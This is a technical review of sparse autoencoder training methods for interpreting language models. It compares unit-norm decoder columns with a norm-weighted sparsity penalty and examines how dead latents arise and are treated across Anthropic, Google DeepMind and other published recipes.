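The result is well known for ordinary ReLU networks. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow preserves the squared length of the weights entering each neuron minus that of the weights leaving it, and notes that the proof extends to biases. *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022) derives the result for two-layer networks with a squared error, and *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) counts one such law for each hidden neuron. The result still holds with the norm-weighted penalty, even if λ is raised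 during training, because the penalty has the same symmetry for every λ.

A plain L1 penalty on unconstrained columns breaks the law. The same calculation then gives a rate of change of −2λ times the latent's average activation, so the encoder steadily shrinks relative to the decoder. Both schemes exist to prevent this rescaling, which lowers the penalty without making the latent sparser.

Transpose initialisation with a zero bias makes the conserved quantity zero, so gradient flow would keep ‖d‖² equal to ‖e‖² + b². At the one-latent optimum with λ = 5, the unit-norm version has an encoder row of length 1 and a bias of −2.5, so the free column would reach a final length of about 1.64. It would turn ten times as fast as a unit-norm column at first, but more slowly than a unit-norm column by the end.

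Adam does not preserve the difference between the squared encoder and decoder weights, as gradient flow does. Suppose x is a single number, the encoder weight is 0.5, the decoder weight is 2 and the bias is fixed at zero. The loss depends only on the product of the two weights, so the encoder's gradient is four times the decoder's. Under gradient flow, the squares of the two weights then change by equal amounts. Adam moves both weights by about the learning rate η, despite their different gradients. If both weights are growing, the encoder's square rises by about η and the decoder's by about 4η, so the difference between the squares changes. The final column lengths in a real run therefore depend on the whole history of gradients, and the only way to find out how much of training the columns stayed short for is to measure them.

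### Latents that stop activating

Neither scheme has a mechanism for reviving a latent that is off on every input. The latent's ReLU outputs zero, so the reconstruction error gives it no gradient. The norm-weighted penalty is zero for an inactive latent at any column length, so it gives no gradient either, and doesn't change that length.

Adam keeps updating such a latent's weights for a short while after its last gradient. Adam's running average of gradients, m, shrinks by a tenth at each step, so if the gradient had been steady, the remaining updates add up to at most about nine full steps. They continue in the direction set by the gradient that switched the latent off, so they are more likely to push it further from firing than to turn it back on.

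After that, a latent in the April 2024 recipe cannot become active again. Its encoder row and bias are fixed and so are the data, so e_i · x + b_i stays below zero on every input for the rest of the run. In the October 2023 recipe, the encoder receives x − b_dec, and the active latents keep changing b_dec as they train, so there is a small chance that a shift in b_dec lifts an inactive latent's pre-activation above zero. That recipe relied mainly on resampling to reactivate latents, which also resets Adam's averages for the weights it replaces. Vafaii and colleagues also reset the averages of resampled latents.

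Some latents counted as dead are only rarely active. When a text activates one after a long gap, Adam takes large steps. With v close to zero and ε negligible, a single gradient moves each weight by about 3.2η immediately and about 32η in total as m decays. This can strengthen the latent or kill it, depending on the sign of the gradient. The arithmetic is the same under both schemes.

So if the norm-weighted penalty leaves fewer permanently silent latents, it must do so by preventing latents from falling silent. The mathematics implies that short columns turn quickly. This may let a new latent find a useful direction before the penalty silences it, but that explanation is conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it.

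Adam also moves the encoder. A full step is about 1 per cent of the length of an encoder row of length 0.1, but about 0.1 per cent for a row of length 1. A latent with a short row can therefore lose its activations in fewer steps, just as a short column can find a good direction in fewer steps. If both schemes start from the same function, however, the comparison favours free columns, because rescaling the column to unit length shrinks the row to 0.01, and the same step is then 11 per cent of the row's length. Whether short free columns protect a latent therefore depends on which unit-norm run we compare them with.

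The timing of the penalty may matter more than column length. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe increases λ from zero to its full value over the first 5 per cent of training, or 10,000 steps in a default run. With steady gradients, a column of length 0.1 could rotate 90 degrees in about 140 steps and a column of length 1 in about 1,400. At step 1,400, λ would be only 0.7, compared with its final value of 5. Noisy gradients would slow both columns, but a unit-norm column might also have enough time to rotate before the penalty became strong if λ increased on the same schedule.

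A direct test would be to train a unit-norm autoencoder from the converted April 2024 starting point, with the same rise in λ, a decoder learning rate ten times higher and an encoder learning rate ten times lower. Its early steps would nearly match those of the free-length run. If it still lost many more latents than that run, early turning speed could not explain the difference.

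## Large training runs before and after the change

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic moved from training dictionaries on a one-layer transformer to training a dictionary with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. It changed its training method several times and described the changes in short notes, which it asked readers to treat like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. Much of the case for using the norm-weighted penalty in large dictionaries relies on these notes.

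### October 2023: resampling and the ultralow density cluster

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with only 128 dimensions in its residual stream. They trained each unit-norm dictionary on about 8 billion activation vectors, and many latents still died. In their experience, more latents died when the learning rate was too high, the batches were too small, the data was repetitive or the run was too long.

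The four rounds of resampling came at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, all in the first tenth of the run, so the recipe did nothing to revive latents that died later. Training diverged when resampling was too frequent.

Bricken and colleagues found that resetting dead latents to point at badly reconstructed inputs worked better than giving them new random weights. The post *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes* reports an outside test with the same result. On several dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, random weights lowered L0 slightly but recovered much less of the language model's performance. Gradually raising the learning rate over the first 1,000 steps, and again after each resampling, also helped, though less.

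A count of dead latents misses those that still activate but appear useless. Bricken and colleagues also measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. In one dictionary, the densities formed two groups, near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. They report, from informal inspection, that almost all latents in the denser group were interpretable and almost none in the other, which they named the *ultralow density cluster*. They suspected that training produced this cluster and that it corresponded to nothing in the transformer. More of its latents died with longer training, so a dictionary could gain dead latents without losing useful ones.

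A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in Bricken and colleagues' sample of 100 million vectors, so it counts as alive. In Anthropic's later sample of ten million tokens, it fires once on average, and if its firings are independent, it has a 37 per cent chance of not firing at all. More latents in the same dictionary count as dead under the later test, so the change of test cannot explain a fall in the share of dead latents.

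The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with the paper. He found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, which suggests that most of the dictionary's capacity was wasted. These rare latents had almost the same encoder row but different decoder columns, and on one input 95 per cent of them fired together. The same encoder direction appeared with different random seeds. When he trained an autoencoder to be orthogonal to that direction, the cluster formed again along a new one.

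### January 2024: ghost grads

By January 2024 Anthropic had trained dictionaries on an eight-layer transformer and on models with billions of parameters. It reported that the share of dead latents grew with dictionary size, and that more than half could easily be dead in very large dictionaries, even with resampling. It did not give these dictionaries' sizes.

Its new remedy, called *ghost grads*, adds a term to the loss that gives dead latents a gradient. At each step the training program does the following:

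1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Run the autoencoder again with only the dead latents, meaning those that have not fired for two million tokens, and replace their ReLU with an exponential.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead latents to half the length of r.
4. Compute the squared error between this scaled output and r.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

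The scaling factors in steps 3 and 5 count as constants when the program computes gradients.

The exponential gives a dead latent the gradient it lacks under ReLU. When the input to the activation function is −3, ReLU returns zero, while the exponential returns about 0.05 and increases with the input. Because step 3 makes the dead latents' output shorter than the residual, the error usually falls when that output grows. It can only grow if the latents' inputs to the activation function rise, and once one of those inputs exceeds zero, the latent fires under ReLU again.

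Ghost grads left very few dead latents, often none, and the resulting autoencoders performed at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of living latents. The method roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Anthropic reasoned that this was often worthwhile, since a dictionary with more than half its latents dead already wastes more than half its computation.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team replicated ghost grads and found them worse than resampling. One possible reason is that step 3 fixes the length of the dead latents' combined output however many there are, so a single dead latent receives a push that thousands would otherwise share. Ghost grads became competitive when the team multiplied the extra term by the proportion of latents that were dead, which shrinks the push when few are dead. The team still saw no compelling reason to give up resampling.

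### February and March 2024: an explanation, and fixes that stopped helping

In February Anthropic proposed an explanation for the ultralow density cluster that also explains Nanda's shared direction. Some of the transformer's neurons are weakly active over the whole dataset. The latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on these neurons. Ordinary latents put similar weight on them but also have large weights on other neurons.

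The October recipe subtracts the decoder bias from x, so a neuron that stays close to zero and has a bias entry of 0.2 reaches the encoder as about −0.2 on every input. An encoder weight of 1 on that neuron lowers the latent's activation by about 0.2 each time, as a more negative encoder bias would. When a gradient step reduces the activation, it therefore lowers the encoder bias and also increases these weights, while the useful weights shrink towards zero. The near-zero neurons are a property of the transformer, so the same encoder direction appears whatever the autoencoder's random seed. The decoder columns look random because they never learned anything.

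Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty kills these latents before they find a useful direction, a problem it called "a constant struggle when training sparse autoencoders". The evidence for the shared direction comes from the weights themselves, and Anthropic checked some implications on larger models. The penalty's role is a hypothesis about how the weights got that way. The hypothesis is still useful for judging later changes because, if it is correct, weakening the penalty early in training or helping a latent find its direction sooner should save some latents.

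In the same February note, Anthropic reported a bug in the ghost grads code. Early in training, the code had treated every latent as dead and applied the extra term to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. This fits the idea that latents are most vulnerable early on, but Google DeepMind's correction suggests another explanation, because spreading the term over every latent also weakens its effect on each one. Anthropic added that ghost grads had been a big improvement for one-layer models but had made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones.

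By March, Anthropic had made other changes, including bug fixes, that lowered its training losses. With those in place, it no longer saw a meaningful benefit from several earlier interventions, including ghost grads and two of the February suggestions (a pruning step and a new value for Adam's β₁). Google DeepMind, working with its own code, had adopted only β₁ = 0 from the February list and found that it sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference.

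The benefit of a fix depends on what else is in the recipe when someone tests it, and so does any claim about which change matters most. In this case, the benefit fell from large to negligible within about two months. The bug fixes also complicate the comparison between October and April, because they do not appear in the April description of the recipe.

### The April 2024 recipe

Anthropic believed the norm-weighted penalty was its most important change but gave no measurement to support this. In the April note, it described how it judged changes in general. It compared losses across several values of λ, dictionary sizes and transformers, on both hidden-layer and residual-stream activations. It was usually pleased with a change that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1 per cent, or simplified training at about the same loss.

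With large numbers of latents, the old October setup frequently had a higher loss, many dead latents or many nearly identical ones. Near-duplicates waste capacity much as dead latents do, but they don't show up in a count of dead latents. With the new recipe, the loss fell consistently as the dictionary grew, and Anthropic had trained autoencoders with "single digit millions" of latents without trouble. Fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead at the end of training, so Anthropic dropped both resampling and ghost grads, neither of which lowered the loss any further.

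The note also gives results for nine runs on small transformers. Each run used 131,072 latents and 200,000 training steps, and five of the runs are shown here. The last column gives the share of the language model's performance that remains when the reconstructions replace the original activations, on a scale where zero is the performance with the activations removed.

| Activations | λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Performance recovered |
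|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, hidden layer | 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| One-layer model, hidden layer | 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| One-layer model, hidden layer | 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |
| Four-layer model, hidden layer | 5 | 69.9 | 0.125 | 92.9% |
| Four-layer model, residual stream | 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |

The dictionaries perform respectably. On the one-layer model, about 39 active latents out of 131,072 recover 96 per cent of the performance. Every row in the table uses the new recipe, so the table shows that it works at this size but not how much worse the old recipe was. The largest October dictionaries had the same number of latents, and a row for the October recipe on the same activations would have shown the combined gain from all the changes. A second row, with the new recipe and unit-norm columns, would have isolated the effect of the penalty.

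Matching these rows to older runs by L0 would also be risky. Anthropic warns that L0 can be unstable. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1 per cent but cut L0 by 30 per cent.

### Everything that changed at once

The penalty was one change among many. The table compares the two published recipes, leaving aside the bug fixes.

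| Part of the recipe | October 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and column length | λ Σ f_i, length one | λ Σ f_i‖d_i‖, any length |
| Starting weights | PyTorch's default random weights | random columns of fixed length, usually about 0.1; encoder is the decoder's transpose |
| Starting decoder bias | geometric median of the data | zero |
| Pre-encoder bias | yes, tied to the decoder bias | none |
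| Data scaling | none described | one constant, so that the average length of x is √n |
| λ during training | no warm-up described | rises from zero over the first 5% of steps |
| Learning rate | constant; decay had not helped | falls to zero over the last 20% of steps |
| Gradient clipping | none described | total gradient length at most 1 |
| Batch size | 8,192 | 2,048 or 4,096 |
| Training steps | 1 million | 200,000 by default |
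| Dead latents | four rounds of resampling | no treatment |

Several of the changes in the other rows could reduce the number of dead latents even without the new penalty. Warming up λ most directly addresses the February hypothesis, since it gives latents time to find a direction before the sparsity penalty reaches full strength.

Transpose initialisation helps for a different reason. At the start of training, the gradient raises a latent's activation if its decoder column points towards what the reconstruction is missing. When the encoder row and decoder column start in the same direction, the latent fires only on inputs that its column at least partly points towards. If they instead start in unrelated random directions, as in October, the column points away from about half the inputs the latent fires on. Adding the column makes the reconstruction of those inputs worse, so training pushes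 the latent towards never firing. A unit-norm autoencoder could use transpose initialisation just as well.

Dropping the pre-encoder bias removes the constant input that let the October latents build up a second negative bias on neurons that stay near zero. The effect should be strongest on hidden-layer activations, which have many such neurons. If an activation has a large constant component, the encoder can still use it to create a second bias.

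The shorter run may also reduce dead latents, since Bricken and colleagues listed too many training steps among the causes. At the defaults, with the larger batch size, the April recipe processes about 820 million vectors, a tenth of October's 8.2 billion. They also listed batches that are too small, so April's smaller batches should increase dead latents.

Judging each row separately can be misleading, as learning-rate decay shows. Bricken and colleagues tried it and saw no gain, yet the April recipe includes it. Either its effect depends on the other settings or it does little in both setups. Anthropic thought parts of the recipe could probably be simplified.

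Anthropic's opinion about the penalty still deserves some weight. The team did not test every choice separately, but it may have tested some, and it had watched many runs across sizes and models. People who have tuned a system for six months often know which change mattered. But the team was judging by the training loss. Anthropic states that the work was explicitly about lowering the loss and that it "didn't grapple with loss not being the ultimate objective". "Most important" therefore means most important for the loss, and the claim provides little evidence about shrinkage or whether people can interpret the latents.

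### May 2024: the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

One month later, Templeton and colleagues applied the April recipe, with the norm-weighted penalty and λ = 5, to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026 with the same figures. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Latents | Share dead | Latents alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
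| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but nearly 22 million of them are dead, so it has only about 11 times as many living ones.

These figures rule out the strongest reading of the April note, that the norm-weighted penalty, alone or with the rest of the recipe, keeps latents alive at every dictionary size. The four-million-latent dictionary is the hardest to reconcile with the note, because it falls within the "single digit millions" that Anthropic had reached "without issues". The note and these figures can still both be correct. April's reports came from other transformers, and the phrase about size follows a sentence about the loss, which can keep falling while latents die. Larger dictionaries also reached lower losses on Sonnet. But "fewer than 1 per cent dead"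 clearly depends on the size of the dictionary and the model under study.

The figures do not show that the norm-weighted penalty failed, either. Nobody has published a unit-norm dictionary of 34 million latents trained on the same activations, so we don't know whether one would have had more or fewer dead latents. January's figure of more than half dead in very large unit-norm dictionaries is a poor baseline because it has no stated dictionary size and comes from different models. Any difference between it and the 65 per cent could be due to size, model or other parts of the training recipe.

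Some of the increase may come from how Templeton and colleagues allocated computation. They chose the number of steps for the largest run using a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts which combination of latents and steps gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. At the scales they tested, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Because this method minimizes loss, dead latents matter only as wasted computation. They also lowered the learning rate for larger runs, following another fitted trend.

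The test for dead latents is also more likely to misclassify working ones as dictionaries grow. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts systematically need larger dictionaries to get a latent. A latent that responds to something appearing once in 50 million tokens has about an 82 per cent chance of not activating in a sample of ten million, so it would usually count as dead even if it worked perfectly. A sample of a billion tokens would separate most such latents from the truly dead ones. Rare concepts could account for some of the 22 million latents counted as dead, but they seem unlikely to account for most.

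The starting weights are another suspect. Anthropic noted in April that the reconstruction error at the start of training grows with the number of latents, and that this might cause problems in very large dictionaries. A short calculation shows why. Let every encoder row and decoder column start with length c, in the same random direction for each latent, with all biases at zero. Each latent then fires on about half the inputs. Averaged over random directions, a single latent contributes c²x/(2n), so m latents together give

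x̂ ≈ (c²m / 2n) x

A single column of length 0.1 adds very little to the reconstruction, but the combined contribution of a million columns is large. Sonnet's value of n is not public. If n = 4,096 and c = 0.1, for example, the first reconstruction is about 1.3 times as long as the input with one million latents, 5 times with four million and 41 times with 34 million. Training to reduce this error then lowers the activation of every latent that fires, which could stop many of them from firing before λ starts to rise.

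Anthropic chose c with n and m in mind, so the real runs may have started closer to the right length. But even at 0.05, the bottom of its stated range, the largest dictionary in this example would begin about ten times too long. It is a conjecture that this overshoot caused the dead latents, but it is easy to test, because shortening the starting columns would remove the overshoot without changing the penalty. The overshoot would also explain how a recipe that works well at 131,072 latents could fail at 34 million with the same loss function.

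Measuring the penalty's effect requires pairs of runs that differ only in the penalty. Google DeepMind researchers later made such a comparison, though with much smaller dictionaries than those used for Sonnet.

### Later recipes

Anthropic's next published recipe, from January 2025, keeps the norm weighting and again treats inactive latents directly. It adds a "pre-act loss", a small penalty on latents that do not fire. Unlike both earlier penalties, this loss gives latents a gradient on inputs where they are inactive, and Anthropic found it "extremely helpful in reducing dead features".

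The encoder now starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by n/m, so that starting activations shrink as the dictionary grows. Anthropic also sets each initial encoder bias so that the latent fires on 10,000/m of inputs at first. With 34 million latents, that is 0.03 per cent of inputs, compared with about half if the biases were zero. Anthropic thinks this is important for avoiding dead latents. λ now warms up over the whole run instead of the first 5 per cent.

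Within a year of calling the norm change its most important one, Anthropic had added two more measures against dead latents and extended a third, so the norm-weighted penalty had evidently not solved the problem. Anthropic again did not test the parts extensively and separately, and it changed the activation function and the shape of the penalty at the same time. The new recipe therefore gives no cleaner estimate of what column length contributes.

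More recent work with large total latent counts does not fill the gap. The 2026 paper by He and colleagues mentions millions of features in its title, but these are spread over many dictionaries of about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The smallest Qwen3 model has one dictionary of each size at three places in each of 28 layers, for a total of nearly seven million latents. He and colleagues penalise the number of active latents directly. Rescaling does not change that number, so their penalty needs no rule about column length, and they state none. They also do not report the share of dead latents. In their comparison of five open suites, the largest dictionaries have 256,000 latents, a quarter of the size at which Templeton and colleagues found about 2 per cent dead.

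## Controlled comparisons of the two schemes

In the closest published test of the norm-weighted penalty, Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on the same language model with each penalty. The two kinds reconstructed about equally well at a given L0, and the norm-weighted ones no longer needed resampling. But other settings changed along with the penalty, and the autoencoders were a variant called Gated. No published pair of runs seems to isolate the change on plain ReLU autoencoders.

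### Gated autoencoders and shrinkage

The activation of a ReLU latent determines both whether the latent fires and how much it contributes, so an L1 penalty that keeps most latents off also shrinks the active ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated autoencoder to separate these two effects. It computes two numbers for each latent:

p_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

q_i = ReLU(exp(r_i) e_i · x + c_i)

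The latent fires if the gate value p_i is above zero, and its activation f_i then equals q_i. Both p_i and q_i use the same encoder direction, so a Gated latent needs only two extra parameters, the scale r_i and the bias c_i.

The loss has three terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ p_i + ‖x − x̂_p‖²

Here x̂_p is the decoder's reconstruction from the gate values instead of the activations. Without this third, auxiliary term, nothing would train the gate to open for useful latents, because a yes-or-no decision provides no gradient. Training treats the decoder as a constant in this term, so the shrunken gate values don't affect the decoder columns.

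In the earlier example of a single latent with a column of length one, a concept of size 10 and λ = 5, the gate value settles at 7.5, as a ReLU activation would. But the penalty does not apply to q, which settles at 10, so the reconstruction is exact. The gate still stays closed for inputs smaller than 2.5.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept every decoder column at length one in both their Gated autoencoders and their baseline ReLU autoencoders. On a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B, the Gated autoencoders had a γ of about one, meaning no shrinkage, while the baseline's γ was below one and fell further as λ increased. The team therefore removed shrinkage by changing what the penalty applies to, while keeping the unit-norm constraint. At many sites in the models they studied, Gated autoencoders also needed half as many active latents for the same fidelity. The baseline dictionaries were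 50 per cent larger to make up for the extra computation in each Gated training step.

The effect on interpretability was much smaller. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues had blinded raters score 342 latents from Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B as interpretable (2), maybe (1) or not (0). Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a one-sided test did not quite rule out equal interpretability (p = 0.06). If removing shrinkage and halving L0 changes the ratings this little, we can infer almost nothing from a small difference between two loss curves about whether people can interpret the latents.

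### Replacing the L1 term

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who developed the Gated autoencoder, told a reader who asked that the penalty from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe would work in that design too. Multiplying each gate value p_i by the length of its decoder column d_i, which turns the penalty into λ Σ p_i‖d_i‖, made the unit-norm constraint and resampling unnecessary.

The new version had a marginally worse trade-off between fidelity and sparsity than the original. Rajamanoharan thought this might be acceptable in exchange for simpler training, which no longer requires rescaling columns or reviving latents.

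The reply also reported the penalty's effect separately from the rest of Anthropic's recipe. Transpose initialisation and a gradual rise in λ helped with either penalty, and the norm-weighted penalty was slightly worse only when both versions had these improvements. Someone comparing the old Gated recipe with a new one containing all three changes could have seen a better curve and wrongly credited the penalty.

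The swap also requires treating the decoder the same way in the auxiliary term and the penalty, either training it through both or holding it constant in both. Rajamanoharan found that these two options performed about equally well, and that both clearly beat freezing the decoder only in the auxiliary term.

A calculation with one latent shows why. Let the concept have size a and the column length s. Training brings qs to a, which makes the main reconstruction exact, and brings ps to a − λ/2. With the decoder frozen only in the auxiliary term, the three terms then push on s as follows:

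- The main reconstruction error is zero, so it exerts no push.
- The auxiliary term treats s as a constant, so it exerts none either.
- The penalty λps has derivative λp, which shortens the column.

The column therefore keeps shrinking while p and q grow to compensate, and training never converges. If the auxiliary term also trains the decoder, it adds a derivative of −2p(a − ps), which equals −λp and exactly cancels the gradient that shrinks the column. That gradient is also absent if the penalty treats s as a constant.

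This adjustment may explain some of the slight loss in performance. In an earlier experiment on a one-layer model with unit-norm columns, Rajamanoharan and colleagues unfroze the decoder in the auxiliary term and got a worse trade-off, presumably because the shrunken gate values then affected the columns. But the version with the decoder frozen in both places did about as well as the unfrozen one, so unfreezing probably doesn't explain all of the loss.

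### The test on Gemma 2 9B

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the comparison formally. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, using 8 billion tokens per dictionary. They covered three layers and three sites within each layer, and varied λ to get a range of sparsities. The two Gated versions compare as follows:

| | Original Gated loss | Norm-weighted Gated loss |
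|---|---|---|
| Penalty | λ Σ p_i | λ Σ p_i‖d_i‖ |
| Column length | 1 throughout | 0.1 at the start, then any length |
| Decoder in the auxiliary term | frozen | trained |
| Dead latents | resampling | no treatment |
| Encoder at the start | transpose of the decoder | transpose of the decoder |
| Rise in λ | first 10,000 steps | first 10,000 steps |

The learning rate, batch size and optimiser settings were also the same, so the test is much better controlled than Anthropic's before-and-after record, in which nearly everything changed.

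The two versions had a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. The paper measures fidelity mainly by how much the language model's loss rises when the reconstructions replace its activations. "Similar" is slightly more favourable to the norm-weighted penalty than "marginally worse", but both descriptions imply that the penalty makes little difference once both versions have transpose initialisation and a gradual rise in λ.

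The difference in dead latents was larger. At layer 20, about 40 per cent of latents were dead under the original loss, even with resampling. The norm-weighted version did not need resampling to avoid dead latents, though the paper's text gives no percentage for it. A latent counted as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in ten million, in a sample of about 10.2 million, so a latent that fired only once counted as dead.

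Losing forty per cent of this dictionary, about 52,000 latents, had little visible effect on fidelity, since the trade-off at layer 20 was still similar. The number of dead latents can therefore change a great deal while the loss changes little, so a claim about one does not establish a claim about the other.

This is the best evidence that the norm-weighted scheme keeps latents alive, but it does not show that the weighting causes the difference, because the two versions also compute different functions at initialization. The starting overshoot suspected in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries could occur here too. Gemma 2 9B has a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions, so with 131,072 latents and zero starting biases, the same formula gives a first reconstruction about 18 times as long as the input if the encoder rows and decoder columns have length 1, and 0.18 times as long if they have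 length 0.1. The unit-norm run could therefore lose many latents before λ has much effect.

However, the overshoot cannot fully explain the dead latents. The JumpReLU autoencoders in the same paper also had unit-norm decoder columns and an encoder initialised as the decoder's transpose, yet they had few dead latents without any resampling. So neither the constraint nor a large starting reconstruction is enough to kill 40 per cent of a dictionary. Something else in the original Gated loss must have contributed, most likely the L1 penalty, since the JumpReLU autoencoders penalise the number of active latents instead of their size.

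The paper does not compare the interpretability of the two Gated versions. Its human raters judged latents from 81 autoencoders, with one Gated autoencoder for each combination of layer, site and sparsity. They found Gated, JumpReLU and TopK latents similarly interpretable, but this is not evidence about the choice of penalty within the Gated design. The paper also does not report γ for the norm-weighted version.

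### Dead latents that the norm-weighted penalty leaves behind

Brzozowski and Chung report that about 20 per cent of latents are dead in standard ReLU autoencoders trained with the norm-weighted penalty, even with only about 4,000 latents. This suggests that column lengths are not the main cause of dead latents, because if they were, norm-weighted training should leave few of them in small dictionaries. The autoencoders were trained on 50 million tokens, using layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

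The April 2024 recipe left fewer than 1 per cent of latents dead in dictionaries 32 times as large, so other settings must matter a great deal. Brzozowski and Chung's learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ is six times Anthropic's suggested default, and Bricken and colleagues listed high learning rates among the causes of dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung raised λ over 5,000 steps, about a fifth of the run, compared with a twentieth in Anthropic's recipe, so a slower rise in λ does not explain Anthropic's lower share of dead latents.

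Brzozowski and Chung blame a different degree of freedom, the relation between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. They measure it with the *alignment score*, the inner product e_i · d_i. Rescaling a latent does not change this score, because it multiplies the row and divides the column by the same factor.

They justify preferring a score of one with the case of a single latent with no bias and no penalty. Perfect reconstruction requires x = (e · x)d, so the input must be a multiple of the decoder column, x = αd, and substituting this gives e · d = 1. A score of one is also right under an L1 penalty. The best single-latent encoder found earlier is a row of length one along a unit-norm column, with a bias of −λ/2. Its score is one, but it shrinks every input by λ/2. A perfect alignment score therefore does not rule out shrinkage, and Brzozowski and Chung treat misalignment and shrinkage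 as separate problems.

Latents in public dictionaries for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B fell into two groups, one with scores near one and the other near zero. In a further set of autoencoders, the score correlated at 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a larger dictionary, and at 0.32 with an automated interpretability score. These measurements come from other autoencoders, so they do not show how many latents in the norm-weighted baseline are misaligned. A low score can also occur when the encoder row and decoder column point in the same direction. For example, transpose initialisation with columns of length 0.1 gives perfect agreement in direction but a score of only 0.01.

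*Aligned training* forces every score to equal one. The training program keeps a free vector z_i for each latent and computes the encoder row from it:

e_i = z_i + ((1 − z_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²) d_i

The added multiple of d_i corrects the part of z_i along the column and doesn't change the perpendicular part. For example, if d = (2, 0) and z = (1, 3), their inner product is 2, so the formula subtracts a quarter of d and gives e = (0.5, 3), whose inner product with d is 1.

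A latent can then no longer stop activating because its encoder row points away from its decoder column, though its bias or the perpendicular part of the row can still stop it from activating. The constraint does not remove the scale ambiguity, so aligned training with an L1 penalty still needs a rule for the length of the decoder columns, and Brzozowski and Chung keep the norm-weighted penalty.

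Aligned training reduced dead latents to near zero on both models and improved reconstruction at a given L0. Both results held at 500 million tokens. A stricter rule, which kept the encoder equal to the transpose of the decoder throughout training, also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse. The part of each encoder row perpendicular to its decoder direction therefore seems useful, perhaps because it lets a latent ignore overlapping concepts.

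The comparison shows that weighting the sparsity penalty by decoder norm is not enough to keep latents alive, even in a small dictionary, and that changing the encoder can remove nearly all the remaining dead latents. It does not test whether this penalty is better than unit-norm columns, because it holds the penalty fixed.

Brzozowski and Chung also measured two aspects of feature quality. To measure stability, they trained pairs of dictionaries from different random seeds, matched each column to its nearest counterpart and averaged the cosine similarities. Pairs of aligned dictionaries were more similar than pairs of standard ones throughout training. The detailed curve is for TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty.

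The other measure comes from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders. In the test for removing spurious correlations, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender are correlated. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions in balanced data. A dictionary scores well if it keeps the two concepts in separate latents.

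On Pythia, aligned dictionaries scored higher at every sparsity. On Gemma, standard training was slightly better up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned training was better above that, by a growing margin. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when an autoencoder must be selective about which latents it activates. Their Gemma result is evidence against this, since a higher L0 means less selection. Researchers usually work with an L0 between 20 and 200, so for a large part of that range, removing the dead latents did not improve this measure of quality on Gemma.

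### When unit-norm columns did better

One older experiment supports the unit-norm constraint. *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* compares two networks that differ only in whether the decoder columns have length one. Both learned 450 columns from small patches of photographs.

| | Free columns | Unit-norm columns |
|---|---|---|
| Useful filters out of 450 | 154 | 374 |
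| Filters that looked like noise | 296 | 76 |
| Mean squared error | 0.00875 | 0.00769 |

The unit-norm constraint more than doubled the number of useful filters and lowered the error by 12 per cent. The difference was greater on handwritten digits, where only seven of the unconstrained filters grew to a substantial length, and even those looked noisy. The unit-norm filters all resembled pen strokes.

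The paper sorted filters by whether the standard deviation of their activations exceeded 0.5. A filter with an unconstrained norm can have small activations without being idle, but the sorting seems sound here because the noisy unconstrained filters also had extremely small norms.

In a variational autoencoder, unlike the sparse autoencoders discussed so far, an unused latent produces random noise. The encoder outputs a probability distribution for each activation and draws a random value from it, and the loss penalises any departure from a fixed distribution centred on zero. A latent that carries no information can match this distribution perfectly and incur no penalty. Shrinking its decoder column to almost nothing keeps the noise out of the reconstruction. A unit-norm column can't shrink, so the noise hurts the reconstruction unless the latent starts to encode something.

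This mechanism is inferred from the loss, whereas the paper suggests that a few filters may take most of the gradient and leave the rest poorly trained. The free columns had no norm-weighted penalty, so the result shows only that unit-norm columns beat unweighted free columns in this kind of network. There is good reason not to expect the same result in a sparse autoencoder, where an unused ReLU latent outputs exactly zero and adds no noise.

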